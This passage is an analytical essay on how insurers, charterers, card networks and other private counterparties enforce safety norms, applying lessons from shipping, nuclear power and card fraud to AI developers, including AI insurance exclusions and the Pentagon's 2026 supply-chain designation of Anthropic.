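P and I clubs share losses in layers too. Shipowners' Club's *The International Group*, written when the group had thirteen clubs, explains that a club paid the first $10 million of a claim itself and all the clubs shared the next $90 million. About 90 reinsurers covered the next $2.1 billion. The clubs would have had to cover anything above that, but this had never happened. Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025) reports that the clubs, which review these terms regularly, approved their sharing and reinsurance contracts for 2026/27 in December 2025.

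Shipowners' Club expected claims from the cruise ship Costa Concordia, which capsized off Italy in 2012, to settle at around $1.5 billion. Reinsurers would pay about $1.4 billion of such a claim under those layers. The shipowner's own club would pay $10 million plus its part of the shared $90 million, or roughly 1 per cent of the total. Most claims are far smaller, and the club pays them in full. Clubs' most direct incentive is therefore to prevent routine accidents such as cargo damage and injuries to crew. Nuclear operators, by contrast, share only the rarest and largest losses.

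Oil companies that hire tankers do not normally insure them. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, victims of a spill generally can't sue the charterer unless it caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea contribute to international funds, which pay for damage above the shipowner's liability limit. Each company's contribution depends on how much oil it receives, so a company gets no reduction for vetting ships more carefully than others do.

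An oil company risks its reputation more directly. After the Erika broke up, French people blamed Total, whose oil washed ashore, much more than the ship's obscure owners. A court fined Total €375,000, the maximum, but damages and years of bad publicity cost the company far more. A charterer that vets a ship badly can also lose legal protection, as Total did, so cautious companies have a reason either to inspect thoroughly or not to inspect at all.

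Card networks bear little fraud themselves. They write rules that assign it to someone else. Until October 2015, the bank that had issued a card usually paid if a criminal copied its magnetic stripe and used the copy in an American shop. Visa, Mastercard and the other networks then moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips, which are much harder to copy. If a criminal used a copy of a chip card to buy an $800 television from a shop that could read only stripes, the shop's acquirer now owed the $800 and could pass the bill to the shop. If the shop had a chip reader but the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank still paid. (Petrol stations had until 2021 to convert their pumps.)

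Under their rules for data breaches, the networks can also estimate what a breach cost the banks that issued the stolen cards, then recover some of it from the acquirer of the merchant that lost the data. After its 2013 breach, Target agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

Visa and Mastercard thus satisfy the third condition only loosely. They have a general interest in preventing fraud, because people might stop using cards they don't trust, but someone else pays for each fraudulent purchase. A counterparty may not need to bear losses itself if it can assign them to a firm that can prevent them. The networks can do this because every bank and merchant in the system has agreed to their rules, whereas an insurer or a customer can't assign losses to firms that have no agreement with it.

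### AI exclusions, and the cover on sale

Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents because a specialised pool covers them. Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI, but no comparable pool exists to cover it.

On January 1, 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley had already gone further in late 2025 with what it called an absolute AI exclusion, for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and several others filed their own exclusions.

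*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Berkley's clause ruled out 39 of the threats. Where insurers had taken a visible position on a threat, 53 per cent of the pairings promised cover, 20 per cent excluded it, and the rest were unclear. The comparison relies on public materials such as product pages and regulatory filings, and Leung and colleagues warn that a count based on actual contracts would find much less cover.

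Trout notes that courts tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous, so an insurer may have to pay for AI losses it never intended to cover. Insurers therefore have a reason to exclude AI explicitly, even before they have had many claims.

A smaller group of insurers sells policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's, launched one in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover to firms that pass its AIUC-1 audit. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced cover linked to AIUC-1 in February 2026. Since 2018, Munich Re has backed performance guarantees, which are sellers' promises to customers that a model will stay accurate.

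These policies suit a company whose customer-service agent invents a refund policy or leaks a customer's data. Their coverage is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. If monitoring cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, that monitoring would be worth $50,000 a year to an insurer with $50 million at stake.

Insurers also have very little experience insuring AI. Armilla and AIUC had sold their policies for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote. A companion study matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three products covered fraud using faked voices or video, the most common type of recent incident.

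Frontier developers also have older, broader policies, which Trout expects to cover most of the harms AI has caused so far. But he thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If attackers used a model to cut off a city's electricity, an insurer might invoke the exclusions for warlike acts and infrastructure failures. Policies also cap the payout for any one mistake. With a limit of $5 million per claim, an insurer would pay at most $5 million in total for a single error, even if 50 victims sued separately.

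Anthropic's disclosures fit this account. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as telling investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies have to describe risks broadly when they sell shares, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic tried to buy more cover and failed. Sellers reported that the company also disclosed rising costs for insuring its directors and officers.

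### Who could pay $20 billion

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars, and some companies combine several. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of surplus (assets minus liabilities), but that surplus has to back all their other policies too.

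Using financial information from 2025, Trout asked which AI developers a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, unlike most start-ups. Anthropic then had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of roughly $60 billion, and Trout thought it might survive by raising more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, which had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024. xAI seemed safer because Elon Musk was backing it and it controlled a valuable supercomputer.

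Those finances are badly out of date. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover a $20 billion bill more than six times over. But Anthropic also has about $800 billion in computing commitments, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a disaster drove away customers, Anthropic's suppliers and the disaster's victims might have to compete for the money that remained.

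OpenAI, with revenue running at more than $40 billion a year, could probably find $20 billion too, though it has very large spending commitments. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has more to lose, but victims would benefit only if a court made SpaceX pay. Shipowners have long limited their losses by putting each ship in a separate company, and one such company owned the Erika.

Smaller developers would probably still be unable to pay. Trout put annualised revenue in 2025 at about $30 million for the French company Mistral and $100 million for Canada's Cohere. A developer in another country might have the money but refuse to pay if its own courts would not enforce a foreign judgment.

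The largest developers could therefore now pay a $20 billion judgment, which is about the most that insurers could cover. A $500 billion catastrophe would still leave them judgment-proof. All of Anthropic's cash, for example, would pay for only about a quarter of the harm. But nobody sells insurance on that scale, so these companies can buy commercial insurance mainly for losses they could bear themselves.

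Trout had already concluded that being judgment-proof was not the industry's main problem. He imagines a rule requiring OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and doubts that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Musk, would act much differently. He puts more weight on competition and overconfidence. His argument is persuasive about cash but leaves out inspection. Unlike a cash reserve, insurance would give an outsider with $20 billion at stake a reason to check how the company uses its models.

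Anthropic's investors have more at stake than its insurers do. If an accident cut the company's value by $100 billion, Amazon's planned 14.7 per cent holding would fall in value by $14.7 billion, about 49 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so they bear none of the cost of harm beyond the point of bankruptcy. Unlike insurers, they also gain if a risky decision pays off.

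### Customers, strangers and shared models

Developers promise to pay some of their customers' losses. Leung and colleagues found these promises, called indemnities, in the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud. They describe them as narrow, mainly covering claims over intellectual property and a model's output, because no developer will accept open-ended liability for everything its customers build. Anthropic's indemnities are uncapped, but an indemnity with no limit on the amount can still cover few kinds of loss. A developer might repay a publisher for an expensive copyright case and owe nothing to a hospital that used the same model to calculate drug doses.

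An indemnity gives the developer a reason to prevent the losses it covers, much as the chip rule does for a shop without a chip reader. It also gives the customer less reason to check the model. For example, a publisher that knows the developer will pay for copyright claims has little to gain from testing whether the model copies novels.

Neither the customer nor its indemnity protects third parties. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer enquiries, and criminals use the same model to attack a water company. The bank's service still works, so it has no loss to claim for and little reason to pay for an inspection, though it might worry about its reputation or new regulation. Liability law could put the water company's loss on the developer if the company can prove who was responsible. The developer's insurer could then bear the loss, unless an exclusion in the policy applies.

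Insurers face a different problem when many of their customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of making a $1 million claim each year. It should expect about $10 million in claims a year. If the firms' accidents are unrelated, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so the insurer can safely hold modest reserves.

Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use one model, and that every claim comes from a fault in that model. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the remaining year all 1,000 firms claim at once, for a total of $1 billion. To survive that year, an insurer would need far more capital, and would have to charge higher premiums to cover the cost of holding it.

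Leung and colleagues consider the one truly new problem in insuring AI to be that a single model's failure can cause losses for many customers at once. They think insurers could not charge enough to cover the largest possible loss without driving customers away. Hurricanes also produce many claims at once, but an insurer can limit how many houses it covers on one stretch of coast and use wind speed to roughly estimate the damage. A faulty model can affect firms in every country and industry, and there is no obvious scale for its severity. None of the insurance products Leung and colleagues examined covers such losses across many customers. They expect insurers to first cap their total losses from any one AI provider, or exclude failures at the provider altogether.

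Correlated losses could also give an insurer a reason to care about a developer it doesn't insure. The insurer with 1,000 customers using one model could lose up to $1 billion if that model fails. It could charge those customers more until the developer agreed to an independent evaluation, and some of them might switch to another model. But the insurer could more easily cap or exclude these losses, which would remove that reason.

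### Can a shared reputation replace a shared pool?

AI developers have no pool that makes them pay for each other's accidents, but they might still lose money when another developer has one. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even another company's, "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", as well as a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Trout compares the damage that one AI disaster could do to the whole industry with the effect of Three Mile Island on the nuclear industry.

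If new rules after an accident delayed every developer's next model by six months, Anthropic alone might lose billions of dollars in sales. Under Price-Anderson, a nuclear operator with one reactor owes at most $166 million for an accident at another company's plant, so AI developers may have a stronger motive to prevent each other's mistakes.

Whether they do depends on how customers and governments react. Utilities in 1979 mostly sold electricity in areas where they had no competitors, so no utility could win the customers of Three Mile Island's owner. A bank that loses faith in one AI developer can move to another within weeks. Suppose an accident at one developer leads to rules that cost a rival $10 billion, while the rival gains customers worth $4 billion. It is $6 billion worse off and would have liked to prevent the accident. If the rules cost it only $2 billion, it comes out $2 billion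 ahead. (These figures are invented too.)

A developer that wants to prevent a rival's accident also has few ways to do so. NEIL can send engineers to inspect a member's plant and can raise that member's premium. OpenAI has no right to inspect Google's data centres, and Google would probably not want a competitor's staff to see its unreleased models. A developer that refuses inspection by its peers does not face a higher premium or lose insurance cover.

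Each developer would also prefer to leave costly precautions to the others. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will host independent evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. That is reasonable for a company that would bear all the losses from slowing down while its rivals shared the benefit. Utilities had the same problem before Three Mile Island, and afterward they solved part of it by creating INPO and NEIL. Fear for the industry's reputation can lead firms to build such institutions, but it doesn't give the institutions the right to inspect a member or raise its premium.

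Reputation can even make firms more secretive. A utility has to report damage for NEIL to pay for it, but an AI developer gets no payment for disclosing an embarrassing incident, and its rivals might be equally content if the public never found out.

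## The threat of exclusion, and when firms believe it

Many shops would lose a large share of their sales if they could no longer take cards. Card networks can impose that penalty, but they also have milder ones they can use more readily. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets out both kinds.

If a shop breaks the card-security standard, Mastercard fines the shop's acquirer. The acquirer can normally recover the money from the shop, often by deducting it from the shop's card takings. After thieves stole card data from the American shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's acquirers. The acquirers recovered the money from Genesco, which then sued Visa.

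| Event | What Mastercard can do |
|---|---|
| A merchant with over 1 million transactions a year breaks the standard | Fine the acquirer up to $25,000, rising to $200,000 for a fourth violation in the same year |
| Thieves steal card data | Require a forensic investigation, and fine the acquirer up to $100,000 for each requirement the merchant broke |
| The acquirer ignores the investigation procedures | Fine it up to $25,000 a day, and assume that any evidence it withholds is unfavourable |
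| The investigation ends | Put a small merchant under the audit rules for the largest ones, and give it 180 days to comply fully |
| The merchant still doesn't comply | Have the merchant cut off, or end the acquirer's own membership |

Fines for four violations by a large merchant in one year total at most $375,000. If the merchant makes 6 million card sales averaging $50, that is about 0.13 per cent of its $300 million in sales. The fines could matter more to the acquirer, which earns only a thin margin on each sale and may be responsible for many careless merchants at once.

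Mastercard also gives firms a reason to be open about breaches. An acquirer must report a breach within 24 hours of learning of it, and Mastercard may reduce the bill if the merchant was following the standard at the time and cooperated afterwards.

### The list of terminated merchants

A merchant that loses its acquirer could apply to another bank. To make this harder, Mastercard runs a shared database called MATCH, which every acquirer of Mastercard payments must use. When an acquirer drops a merchant for certain reasons, such as fraud, illegal sales or breaking the security standard, it must add the merchant to MATCH within five days. A merchant can't avoid this by leaving first, because the acquirer must still list the merchant if it has reason to believe that one of those conditions exists.

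Other acquirers must search the database before they sign a new merchant. They can search by address, tax number and owner as well as by name, and the software matches names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ". A search may therefore still find an owner who closes one shop and opens another under a new name. For up to a year, an acquirer that has searched for a merchant can get an alert if another acquirer adds that merchant to the database. Records stay in the database for five years.

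Mastercard lets each acquiring bank decide whether to sign a listed merchant, much as each oil company makes its own decision after reading a tanker inspection report. But a bank that signs a merchant with a record of fraud will be held responsible for any new fraud, so it has good reason to refuse or to charge more.

### CardSystems and Heartland

The networks have also cut off firms larger than shops, such as CardSystems Solutions, which processed card payments for about 110,000 American merchants. In May 2005 CardSystems found that an intruder had planted a program on its computers to copy card data. The breach exposed up to 40 million cards, and the program extracted data from 239,000 account numbers, according to American Banker's *Data Losses*.

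CardSystems should not have been storing much of this data. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing that July, David Watson, chairman of the company's acquirer, Merrick Bank, testified that investigators had found CardSystems had been keeping transaction data against the networks' rules since 1998 (*Credit Card Data Processing*, 2006). An auditor from Visa's approved list had missed this, and Visa had certified the company in June 2004.

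Visa and American Express announced in July 2005 that they would stop using CardSystems on October 31, as its chief executive confirmed in testimony to a congressional hearing (Perry, 2005, *Written Testimony of John M. Perry*). Mastercard instead gave CardSystems until the end of August to fix its security. The three networks had roughly the same evidence but reached different decisions. American Express had little to lose, since CardSystems handled less than 1 per cent of its transactions. Public attention may also have mattered, since the announcements came in the same week as the hearing, and Representative Carolyn Maloney suggested that the hearing had prompted them.

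Perry told the committee that his company, CardSystems, with 115 employees, was facing "imminent extinction". He argued that it was being punished for coming forward, and that other firms would now have less reason to report a breach. But Mastercard testified that it and several banks had noticed a pattern of fraud and traced it to CardSystems before the company found the program.

Still, Perry's warning makes sense for breaches that nobody else can detect. To use invented figures, suppose a network learns of 60 per cent of breaches, because firms report many of them, and refuses half the firms it learns about. A firm that has a breach then faces a 30 per cent chance of refusal. If the network starts refusing 90 per cent of the firms it learns about, and firms respond by hiding so many breaches that it learns of only 30 per cent, the chance falls to 27 per cent despite the harsher punishment.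 Mastercard's current policy of reducing the bill for firms that cooperate should help to limit this effect.

Pay By Touch bought CardSystems' assets in December 2005, so the business continued under a new owner. The threat of exclusion probably cost the original owners a great deal, but it did not leave 110,000 merchants without a processor.

Heartland Payment Systems disclosed a much larger breach in January 2009. Thieves had taken data from as many as 130 million cards. Heartland handled about 100 million transactions a month and was one of the biggest processors in the United States. Visa removed it from its list of compliant companies in March and placed it on probation, but let it keep processing payments. By May Heartland had passed a new assessment and was back on the list. It later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

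Heartland's size probably protected it, because cutting it off would have disrupted far more sales than cutting off CardSystems. But the companies' conduct alone could explain why Visa treated CardSystems more harshly. CardSystems had spent years storing data it was supposed to delete, while thieves captured Heartland's data as it passed through the network. Still, a processor of Heartland's size could conclude from the case that it was more likely to face a large bill than permanent exclusion.

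### Lawful businesses and the right to appeal

Critics object that networks and banks can use the same power against businesses that break no law. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam, removed some adult games, saying they might violate the rules of its payment processors, card networks and banks. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search results while it reviewed them. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had been pressing payment companies to act against games that depicted rape and incest.

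Mastercard replied on August 1 that it had not reviewed any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases but expected merchants to prevent unlawful ones. Valve answered that Mastercard had dealt with Valve's payment processors and their banks, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage its brand.

Both accounts could be accurate. A processor that fears a fine, or the loss of its own access, may forbid more than the network's rules do. Valve then has to satisfy the processor, even if Mastercard would have allowed the sale. A game developer who loses income this way may find no one who accepts responsibility for the decision.

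Appeals are limited as well. A merchant on the MATCH list can ask the acquirer that listed it to remove it, and the acquirer must reply within 30 days. But Mastercard allows removal only if the acquirer says it made a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor security proves that it now meets the standard. In the first case, the bank that dropped the merchant decides whether its own listing was a mistake. An acquirer billed for a breach can appeal to Mastercard, but it must pay a $5,000 fee, and Mastercard makes the final decision.

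Mastercard does offer merchants some protection. It forbids acquirers to threaten merchants with the list to collect debts over minor matters, and requires them to tell a listed merchant the reason. A merchant that has fixed its security can apply for removal itself if its old acquirer won't help. Networks can also fairly argue that they need to act quickly, because a fraudulent shop could take thousands of payments while a court considered its case. That argument is stronger for fraud and stolen data than for a lawful game that some people find offensive.

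### Refusing a ship or a reactor

Port officials can detain a tanker or turn it away if it lacks the insurance certificate the conventions require. Failing vetting usually does less harm, because the tanker loses the best charters but can still carry cargo for less demanding customers. The owner can also repair the ship and ask for another inspection, so rejection need not be permanent.

Nuclear insurers would find it harder to refuse a customer. Because a reactor's licence depends on property insurance, an operator that could not replace lost cover would have to stop generating electricity. By cancelling a policy, NEIL could therefore close a plant worth billions of dollars that belongs to one of its own members. Officials would also have to decide how to keep the site safe while its owner had no income from it. An operator therefore has reason to doubt that NEIL would cancel its policy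 over a poorly trained shift. It can more easily believe that NEIL will raise the premium or send engineers back to insist on changes.

### A second market for tankers

Sanctions on Russian oil show what can happen when many firms lose access to the usual insurers at once. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from insuring or shipping seaborne Russian crude sold to other countries for more than $60 a barrel. They wanted to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market. The rule covered the International Group's clubs because they depend on Western insurers and reinsurers.

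Traders responded by buying hundreds of old tankers and insuring them elsewhere or not at all. Many of these ships also sailed without inspections by the major oil companies, which no longer wanted the cargo. By the end of 2025 the European Union had blacklisted more than 500 ships for their part in this trade.

Some tankers that carried Russian oil had worthless insurance. Norwegian investigators found that a company called Ro Marine had issued insurance certificates without a licence, including to some of these tankers. In May 2023 the Pablo, a 26-year-old tanker that had reportedly carried Iranian oil, exploded off Malaysia. Three of its crew were lost, and the authorities struggled to find an owner or insurer who would pay to remove the wreck. If the tanker had been full, coastal residents might have had nobody to claim compensation from.

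The 2012 insurance cut-off against Iran worked much better. Russia exports far more oil than Iran did, so it could support a larger fleet and more insurers of its own. It also had large customers in India and China, and some port authorities accepted certificates from insurers that other ports distrusted.

Western governments excluded these ships for reasons other than safety, but in doing so they made safety exclusions less effective. The owner of a badly kept tanker that failed vetting in 2021 might have sold it for scrap. By 2023 the owner could often sell it at a good price to someone who wanted it to carry sanctioned oil. In the firm's decision, r had risen for every old tanker, including those that the clubs and oil companies would have refused anyway.

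The excluders also could no longer monitor what they had excluded. A club can order repairs to a ship only while it insures that ship. Before refusing a whole group of firms, counterparties would need to ask whether the group is large and profitable enough to build its own market.

### What makes a threat believable

A firm has more reason to believe a threat that would cost the counterparty little to carry out. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer could refuse to renew a customer's policy, which would cost the customer $5 million, or raise the premium by $200,000. If the customer puts the chance of refusal at 2 per cent and the chance of a higher premium at 90 per cent, its expected loss is $100,000 from refusal and $180,000 from the higher premium, so the smaller penalty deters it more.

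Smaller penalties can also make the threat of exclusion more believable. A merchant that has already paid three fines knows that Mastercard is watching, and its acquirer has had time to plan for losing it as a customer. Mastercard also commits in advance not to extend the deadline for a merchant that has suffered a breach, which leaves the merchant less room to plead for more time.

Shared records strengthen the threat of exclusion because they leave an excluded firm with worse alternatives. A shipowner's claims record goes with it when it changes clubs, and when a merchant dropped by one bank applies to another, the new bank will find the merchant's name in MATCH. As the sanctioned tankers show, such records restrain a firm only while the counterparties who read them control most of the business.

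Finally, the firm has to believe that complying will spare it. If a counterparty refuses everyone, or refuses firms at random, a firm gains nothing by behaving well. Many insurers are now treating AI this way. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed requests in 2026 to exclude AI from corporate policies, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such requests, according to CSIS, which calls this regulating by withdrawal. An exclusion that applies to every customer gives none of them a reason to test a model more carefully. By contrast, the insurer Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before it will cover them, so good answers improve a customer's chances.

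### Who could afford to drop an AI developer

An insurer that dropped a leading AI developer would lose only one customer's premium, and might be relieved to avoid a risk that it can't estimate. The developer can therefore believe the threat, but it has little to fear from losing its insurance as long as it can promise to pay customers' claims from its own money.

Business customers can leave cheaply too, especially if their software already works with several models, so Anthropic would believe a threat to leave. But most of them spend so little that hundreds would have to make the same demand before Anthropic would lose more by refusing than by adopting a costly safety measure.

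A threat by Amazon to cut off Anthropic's computing would be much harder to believe. Suppose Amazon makes a 20 per cent profit (an invented figure) on Anthropic's $110 billion commitment, or $22 billion over the life of the contract. An accident that cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion would cost Amazon $14.7 billion as a shareholder. Even if Amazon were certain of such an accident, it would lose more by ending the contract than by letting the accident happen. It would have more reason to act if the accident could also bankrupt Anthropic, which would end the contract anyway, or lead to lawsuits against Amazon.

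The cloud companies could more plausibly stop selling a model temporarily. Their sales of Anthropic's models averaged about $1.3 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If they still kept 16 cents of every dollar, suspending those sales for a month would cost them a combined $200 million or so in fees. Anthropic would lose up to $1.1 billion, depending on how much customers bought from it directly instead. It would cost a cloud company even less to withhold only the newest model until an outside evaluator had tested it.

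App stores faced a similar choice in January 2026, after xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores, but neither had done so by the end of the month. A store that excludes a developer risks more than lost fees, because it must expect to defend its decision in court. Elon Musk's companies were already suing Apple, which they accused of favouring OpenAI, and Google would have been excluding a direct competitor.

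### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government excluded Anthropic from military work in 2026, in a dispute over limits the company had set on the use of its Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

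Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI companies to permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

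Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one of the resulting designations to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it for defence work. By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Nolan reported.

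Hegseth's threat was believable by almost any standard. He set a date, Anthropic could see that he had the power to act, and he acted within days of the deadline. Anthropic refused anyway, and it could afford to, because the whole contract was worth about 1.2 per cent of what the company earned in the first half of 2026. It also had reasons other than profit to care about the restrictions, and the simple inequality for the firm's decision leaves those reasons out.

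Anthropic could lose more from the designation than from losing the contract. It warns in its share filing that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation whatever the courts decide, and that customers may delay purchases, not buy at all, or demand extra protection in their contracts. For example, a defence contractor that uses Claude for other work might find it simpler to stop using it altogether. The exclusion would then extend further than it does under the court's ruling.

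Buyers can use their power to enforce whatever norms they prefer. Anthropic considered its restrictions safeguards, but the Pentagon considered them a danger to military operations. Giving large customers more influence over AI developers would therefore also give those customers more power to press them to remove safeguards.

Governments face a legal limit that private customers do not. The California judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech under the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. If a bank stopped buying from Anthropic because it disliked the company's public statements, Anthropic would have no grounds to sue under the First Amendment.

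The 180-day deadline also suggests that leaving a developer is hard, since even a department that considered Claude a security risk allowed itself up to six months to replace it. A customer whose staff have built Claude into many systems may be slower to carry out a threat to leave than one that uses it only to draft emails.

### Eighteen days without two models

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 was far more abrupt. It suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). American customers therefore lost access too.

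The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review of its national-security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Anthropic could not avoid the order, because it could not lawfully offer the two models to foreigners under different terms. The Commerce Department did not need a contract with Anthropic and gave up no revenue. A cloud company that withdrew the same models for 18 days would have lost fees and angered customers, and Anthropic could have kept selling the models directly.

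## Whether private enforcement made these industries safer

Large oil spills, emergency reactor shutdowns and counterfeit-card fraud all became much rarer while oil companies, insurers and card networks were enforcing safety norms. Over the same years, governments tightened their own rules and equipment improved. Nobody knows how much these problems would have declined without private enforcement, so the declines alone can't show how much it contributed.

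### Tanker spills

ITOPF has recorded tanker spills since 1970 and classes those above 700 tonnes as large. The figures below combine its *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* with its earlier counts. The figures for the 1970s and 1980s are approximate.

| Decade | Large spills | All spills of 7 tonnes or more | Tonnes of oil lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 245 | 790 | 3.2 million |
| 1980s | 94 | 450 | 1.2 million |
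| 1990s | 77 | 358 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 32 | 181 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 18 | 63 | 164,000 |

Two-thirds of the fall in large spills came between the 1970s and the 1980s. Oil companies didn't open the SIRE database until 1993, so it can't explain that part, although some companies were already vetting ships themselves. P and I clubs had been insuring shipowners for more than a century when spills peaked, so their existence can't explain the improvement either, though they may have become stricter.

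There are plenty of other explanations. Less oil moved by sea in the early 1980s, after prices soared. European port authorities began coordinating their inspections of foreign ships in 1982, and a stricter pollution treaty took effect the next year. From the 1990s, American and international rules required new tankers to have double hulls and gradually forced out single-hulled ones. Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011, from American accident records, that a double hull reduced the oil spilled in a tanker accident by 62 per cent on average. Satellite navigation must have helped too. Some charterers refused single-hulled tankers before the law did, so vetting may be partly responsible for the switch to double hulls.

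Large spills are now so rare that even a big effect from vetting would be hard to detect. If vetting prevented a fifth of the large spills that would otherwise have happened in the 2010s, there would have been about 22 without it instead of 18, but chance alone often moves a decade's total by four or five. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics* (2018) says that detailed statistical analysis of large spills is rarely possible. The volume of oil spilled is an even worse guide, because a single accident, the loss of the Sanchi off Shanghai in 2018, accounted for about 70 per cent of the decade's total.

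The improvement has also stopped, at least for now. ITOPF (2025) counted six large spills in 2024, and three more followed in 2025. The total of nine is half the number recorded in all of the 2010s. The increase coincides with the growth of the fleet that carries sanctioned oil without the usual insurance or vetting. But ITOPF does not normally name the ships, so it is hard to tell whether they belonged to that fleet, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

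Researchers could learn more by comparing the later accidents of tankers that passed vetting with those of tankers that failed. They would need the oil companies' private decisions as well as the SIRE reports. They would also have to account for rejected ships probably being more dangerous to begin with.

### Reactor performance

American nuclear plants improved even more. The average plant had almost 2.5 significant events in 1985 and 0.1 in 2007, according to NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. A significant event has serious safety implications, such as a shutdown with complications or damaged fuel. Automatic emergency shutdowns of running reactors fell from over 500 to about 50 a year. The median plant had 7.3 of these shutdowns in 1980 and none in 2000, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry*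 (2020) by NEI, the industry's trade association. The average continued to fall, from 0.64 per reactor in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008, according to *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*.

People disagree about who deserves credit for making nuclear power safer. NRC points to its own reforms after Three Mile Island, including at least two resident inspectors at every site and immediate reporting of serious events. NEI credits the utilities, NRC and the industry's peer-evaluation body, INPO, but does not list insurers. Trout writes that the industry improved "in no small part thanks to insurers". Each has an interest in the answer. NRC is assessing its own work, NEI represents the utilities, and Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.

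It is hard to tell whether private enforcement made nuclear plants safer, because the NRC's reforms, INPO and the insurer NEIL all arrived within a few years of the Three Mile Island accident and affected the whole industry. No group of American plants stayed outside INPO while facing the same regulator, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

Ownership changed more gradually, so its effects are easier to study. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. These companies lost more money than the utilities had when a plant was shut. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found in 2014 that safety improved after the sales. Part of the later improvement may therefore have come from owners who wanted to keep their plants running.

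There is better evidence that nuclear insurers can recognise a dangerous plant. American Nuclear Insurers uses inspections to give each site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and an INPO safety index. He also cites a 1981 study that found that insurers' premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's latest estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and the later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure.

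Still, an insurer can judge risk well without reducing it. A plant manager might pay the surcharge and change nothing, or might fix the fault because the NRC had also found it. To separate the insurers' effect, a researcher would need to compare plants that faced the same regulator but different financial penalties for the same fault.

### Card security and counterfeit cards

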